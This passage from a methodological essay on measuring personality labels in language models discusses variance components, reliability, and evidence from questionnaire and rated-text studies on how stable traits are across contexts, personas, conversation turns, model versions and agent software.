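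Labels can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model averages 0.1 on the J side of the threshold across all contexts, with the same variances as before. In a context that moves it one standard deviation (0.32) towards P, its pool mean would be 0.22 on the P side, and about 94% of sets of 50 texts would get a P. Yet the model would lean towards J in about 62% of contexts and towards P in the rest. Two random contexts would have only a 53% chance of giving the same top letter.

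### Estimating the variances

The researcher estimates the variances from the scores. V(residual) is the average variance among texts by one model in one context. To estimate V(model by context), the researcher takes each model's mean in each context, subtracts that model's overall mean and that context's overall mean, and adds back the grand mean. The variance of the results, with the usual correction for the means already subtracted, estimates V(model by context) + V(residual)/m. In the example, with m = 50 texts per context, this variance should be about 0.12. Subtracting V(residual)/m, or 1/50, leaves 0.10 for V(model by context).

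The variance of the models' overall means should be about 0.052 with ten contexts. Subtracting 0.12/10 leaves 0.04, which is V(model). In a small study the result can be negative, which means the data contain no sign of general differences between models.

V(model) is hard to estimate with few models. Under the usual normal assumptions, a 95% interval for the variance of the overall means runs from 0.3 to 14 times the estimate with four models, and from 0.6 to 2.1 times with twenty. Several sizes of one developer's model probably resemble one another, so they provide less information about this variance than the same number of unrelated models.

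To measure how much of the model-by-context variation persists, the researcher compares two samples with different prompts, as in the table of invented profiles. The covariance between the table's two columns is 0.10, so about that much variance recurs in the second sample. Estimating a profile reliably takes more texts than estimating an average. With the variances in the example, a completely stable profile would have an expected correlation between samples of about 0.50 with 10 texts per context, 0.83 with 50 and 0.98 with 500. A low correlation from a small sample is therefore weak evidence that the profile is unstable.

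The reliability formula leaves out V(context) because a context that shifts every model's score equally doesn't affect how the models compare. But a Myers-Briggs letter depends on a fixed threshold, so V(context)/c belongs in the denominator when the claim is that a model "is" a J. If V(context) were 0.20, reliability would fall from 0.77 to 0.56 with ten contexts, and from 0.29 to 0.12 with one. Saying one model is more J-like than another is safer than giving either a type, and it also removes any error the classifier makes equally for all models in a context, though not errors specific to one model.

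Contexts can overlap as well. Combining five roles with four subjects gives 20 contexts, but each role appears in four of them. Suppose 0.06 of the model-by-context variance comes from roles, 0.03 from subjects, and 0.01 from particular combinations. With 25 texts per context, the reliability would be 0.65, compared with 0.85 for 20 unrelated contexts. Combining roles and subjects is still worthwhile, because it separates the effects of the two, which the 2024 study changed together.

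For a fixed number of texts, more contexts always improve reliability, but a new role may need a new prompt, source material and checking. If preparing a context takes as much work as generating 1,000 texts, the best number of texts per context in this example is about 100, the square root of 1,000 × V(residual)/V(model by context). If a classifier reads texts in sets of 50, each set should come from a single context, because mixing contexts would hide the differences between them. Each context therefore needs at least 50 texts.

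### Evidence from questionnaires

Four recent studies each vary some of these conditions. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of tests called PERSIST. Two of the four studies used only questionnaires, so they provide only indirect evidence about labels inferred from text.

| Study | Models | Scored material | Conditions varied |
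|---|---|---|---|
| Tosato and colleagues | 25 open models | Questionnaire answers | Question order, wording, conversation history, persona |
| *PTCBENCH* | Four models, two agent systems | Questionnaire answers | Locations and life events |
| *Stable Personas* | Seven models | Questionnaire answers and rated text | Separate conversations, point in the conversation, prompt format |
| Nagao and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | Rated text | Role, assigned trait, style, language |

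Tosato and colleagues collected over two million responses from models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters. The models rated statements from 1 to 5 on a Big Five questionnaire and another that measures narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. For the main test, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and presented the statements one by one in 250 random orders, keeping earlier statements and ratings in the prompt. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, ratings of the same statement had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points across orders.

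A trait score varies less than the answer to a single question, because it averages eight to ten answers. If the answers varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would become about 0.1 for the trait. They probably don't vary quite independently, since one earlier answer could influence several later ones.

Larger models also answered more consistently. Tosato and colleagues suggest that this may partly be a ceiling effect, because the larger models' more extreme answers left less room to vary. Keeping the conversation history made models with at least 50 billion parameters more consistent and smaller models much less consistent. Compared with reordering alone, using 100 rewordings of each question increased variation in the larger models but had no significant effect in the smaller ones. These two comparisons included only four larger models and 19 smaller ones.

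Asking a model to play a Buddhist monk made its answers steadier, while asking it to play someone with schizophrenia made them less steady. In a separate test at temperature 0.6, which also included two Claude models, answers varied more when models reasoned before responding. Rewriting the questionnaires to suit language models did not significantly change how much the answers varied.

Tosato and colleagues conclude that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. This claim is stronger than the results support, because consistency improved with model size and the study measured only self-descriptions. The effect of question order also has no direct counterpart in a pool where the model writes each text in a new conversation, because no earlier answers can influence the text.

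*A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found instability. When people and models answered questionnaires repeatedly, the models' scores varied significantly more than the people's, and rewording the items made the models' answers inconsistent. Contreras found very high correlations between repeated runs, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Those correlations compare models with one another, so they can be high even if every model's answers change a little between runs, as long as the differences between models are larger.

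*PTCBENCH* gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b, then repeated it after telling the models they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events. Here, too, scores barely varied between neutral trials. But under "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Gemini's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points with a new relationship or marriage. The figures for Claude are hard to interpret because the paper's text describes changes of more than 12 points under divorce, while a summary table shows almost none.

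These shifts don't necessarily mean that the models are unstable. The prompt included an instruction to take the situation into account, and describing a recently divorced person as less outgoing is a reasonable way to follow it. The instruction also complicates the comparison with people. *PTCBENCH* describes the models' reactions to life events as often ten times larger than people's, but the human studies followed people through real events, without instructions to imagine a divorce and answer accordingly.

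Explicit personality instructions remained fairly effective in the same study. GPT-4o-mini's average extraversion was 52.5 when the prompt asked for a high level, 34.9 for a medium level and 20.9 for a low level. When the prompt asked for a high level, divorce lowered extraversion by only 3.3 points, about a third of the drop when the prompt specified no level.

Sampling settings may also matter, though the evidence is weaker. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave a Big Five questionnaire to six small models at temperatures from 0 to 2. Temperature correlated positively with extraversion (0.50) and negatively with neuroticism (−0.59), but not significantly with the other three traits. They ran the questionnaire only once at each temperature, so they could not tell whether a particular model's answers changed because of temperature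 or by chance.

### Evidence from rated text

*Stable Personas* used both kinds of measurement, so its results show how far the two differ. Seven models, including GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD characteristics, or received no persona. In each conversation, the model described a typical workday and filled in a questionnaire about itself. Three language models then rated the descriptions with a matching questionnaire for observers, without seeing the persona. Both questionnaires had a maximum score of 36.

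With no persona, the models gave themselves an average of 14.7, but the raters gave their workday descriptions only 2.2. The raters were probably fairly accurate, because their average ratings on a sample of 20 descriptions agreed closely with those of five psychologists. As in Contreras's study, the models' answers about themselves were a poor guide to how their writing came across.

Self-reports and ratings were nonetheless repeatable. Over about 50 conversations for each combination of model, persona and prompt, both clearly separated the three levels. For the high persona, the standard deviation across all models and prompts was 2.6 points for self-reports and 2.7 for ratings. Differences among three prompt formats meant to be equivalent explained less than 1% of the variance. For the moderate persona, though, ratings averaged 17.6 when the prompt described the characteristics in words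 and 13.4 when it gave them as numbers on a scale. That four-point difference could easily move a borderline model across a threshold.

Nagao and colleagues studied only text, generating 1,080 conversations each in English and Japanese across all combinations of trait instruction, role and style. Role affected openness more than the instruction did. For neuroticism, the instruction explained an estimated 93% of the variation and role only 3%, so a model told to be neurotic sounded neurotic in every role.

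Extraversion is the most useful case for the three accounts of disposition. The instruction explained 29% of the variation and role 25%, but the interaction between them explained none. Being told to be extraverted raised GPT-5.2's score by about the same amount whether it was chatting, selling or shopping. Epstein's averages would capture this difference between the two versions well, although the absolute level changed with role.

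For conscientiousness, the interaction between instruction and role accounted for 20% of the variation, more than either did separately. The instruction changed the score by different amounts in different roles, so an average over roles would hide much of this variation. All the study's conversations came from one model, so it is unknown whether a real difference between two models would act like these instructed differences.

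Style instructions had strong effects too. In casual chat, asking for an emotional or rational style explained 64% of the variation in conscientiousness, compared with 7% for the instruction to be conscientious. Even with no trait instruction, a rational style made GPT-5.2 seem more conscientious and less extraverted, and an emotional one made it seem more agreeable. Researchers comparing roles should therefore check whether the prompts also ask for different styles.

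Changing the language made much less difference. The typical gap between matching English and Japanese conditions was 0.30 to 0.50 points on a five-point scale, depending on the trait. When Nagao and colleagues had a second language model rate the English conversations, its average scores differed from the first rater's by 0.28 to 0.57 points. For openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, switching languages changed the scores less than switching raters did. Neuroticism was the exception, differing by 0.50 points between languages and 0.28 between raters.

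### Stability over time and model versions

Retesting a person after several months shows whether a trait has survived changes of mood and circumstance. A language model's parameters stay fixed after training, and unless the system saves memories, each new conversation starts from the same state, with no mood carried over from the last. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it with the same software and prompts a year later will get texts from practically the same distribution. Such a retest is bound to show stability, so it adds little evidence about disposition beyond what a larger first sample would provide.

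Time does matter within a conversation, where each reply becomes part of the input for the next. In a second experiment, *Stable Personas* followed 1,370 conversations for 18 turns with a neutral partner who asked simple questions. Between turns 6 and 18, the models' average self-reports changed by no more than 0.4 points for any persona, but the raters' average score fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for the high persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The high persona's drop was largest in GPT 5.1, at 5.5 points, and smallest in Claude, at 1.6.

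The personas may have faded less than these ratings suggest. The conversation may have drifted to topics that gave the model less chance to show the persona, and raters may judge a long transcript differently from a short one. Agreement between the raters also fell, from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. Ratings for models without a persona hardly changed, from 1.4 at turn 6 to 1.8 at turn 18. Testing them comes closer to testing a model's own tendencies, although scores so near zero could not have fallen much.

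Researchers should take all the texts in a pool from the same point in a conversation, or record each text's turn so that they can compare early and late ones. Song and colleagues used single posts and comments, so they couldn't test whether the labels would have lasted through a long exchange.

The date of testing matters for commercial models, because a company can replace the model behind a product name or change its hidden instructions. Nagao and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a dated version, gpt-5.2-2025-12-11. A researcher who has to use a product name can include a fixed set of prompts on every date, because if all the prompts used fresh news each time, a change in the news could look like a change in the model.

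Detecting small changes takes many texts. With 500 independent texts from each of two dates, a comparison at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 0.18 standard deviations. With 4,500 texts from each date, it has the same chance of detecting a shift of about 0.06. Pairing replies to the same prompt across the two dates makes smaller shifts detectable.

If a product varies between dates, the reliability formula needs another term in its denominator, V(model by date) divided by the number of dates. Suppose V(model by date) is 0.02. Then 500 texts, 50 from each of ten contexts, would give a reliability of 0.56 if the researcher collected them all on one date, and 0.68 if they came from three dates.

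A new version of a model has different parameters, so it is better to treat it as a different model until there is evidence that it behaves like the old one. Kocielnik and colleagues found both similarities and differences between versions, though they measured how well stated intentions predicted behaviour within a conversation, not inferred personality. The average correlation was 0.38 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.50 for Llama 4 Maverick, but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These models differ in size as well as release date, so the differences in correlation may not come from the newer training. Even so, a claim about "Claude" or "Llama" in general needs several versions in the sample, just as a claim about roles in general needs several roles.

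A model's exact version does not fully specify what a researcher is measuring. *PTCBENCH* tested GPT-4o-mini alone and inside two agent systems, AutoGen and CAMEL, which add instructions and steps around the model. Across several locations, conscientiousness typically fell by about 2 points for the model alone and by nearly 20 for AutoGen. The model's parameters were the same, so the difference must have come from the surrounding software, its instructions, or chance variation between runs. Studies of inferred labels should report the system prompt and any such software along with the model's name and version.
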